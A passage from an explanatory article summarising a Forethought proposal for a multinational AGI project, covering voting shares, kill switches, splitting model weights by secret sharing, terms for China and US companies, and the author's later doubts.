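The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. The eight other founders would hold 15 percent between them, bringing the founders' total to 67 percent. They could pass a major decision against everyone else's opposition only if all nine voted together.

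Physical safeguards would protect the arrangement if the US government changed its mind. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, can be pictured as a line on a graph. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each member knows one other point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because lines of every slope pass through it, but any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret. With more complicated curves, the project could require three, five or all nine members to act together.

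The split would protect stored copies better than ones in use. To run the model, the project would have to combine the weights in a data centre, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. A president who wanted to keep the model might try to seize it there before the other founders could use their kill switches. Forethought accepts that Washington might refuse the switches altogether. Its milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

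China could join as an ordinary member by investing and accepting the limit on its own training. In return, it would get a share of the profits, the right to buy advanced chips and a small vote. Even if China bought all of the 23 percent of shares reserved for later members, it couldn't block a major decision. Countries that refused the training limit would lose access to AI-related trade with the members. China would probably accept these terms only if it expected the United States to reach AGI first anyway.

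American companies are the other obstacle. Congress would first have to pass a law banning them from training frontier models on their own. Those that didn't win the project's contract would lose the business their value depends on. They could buy non-voting shares in the project, but their shareholders would probably sue over the remaining losses.

Forethought lists reasons why Washington might still agree. Allies would share the cost, contribute researchers and secure the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem far-fetched today, but argues they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

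The plan is tentative, and the author has since become less sure that the world needs it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get companies to solve alignment. AI may also speed up its own development less than the author had expected, which would give governments more time to act without taking over the work.
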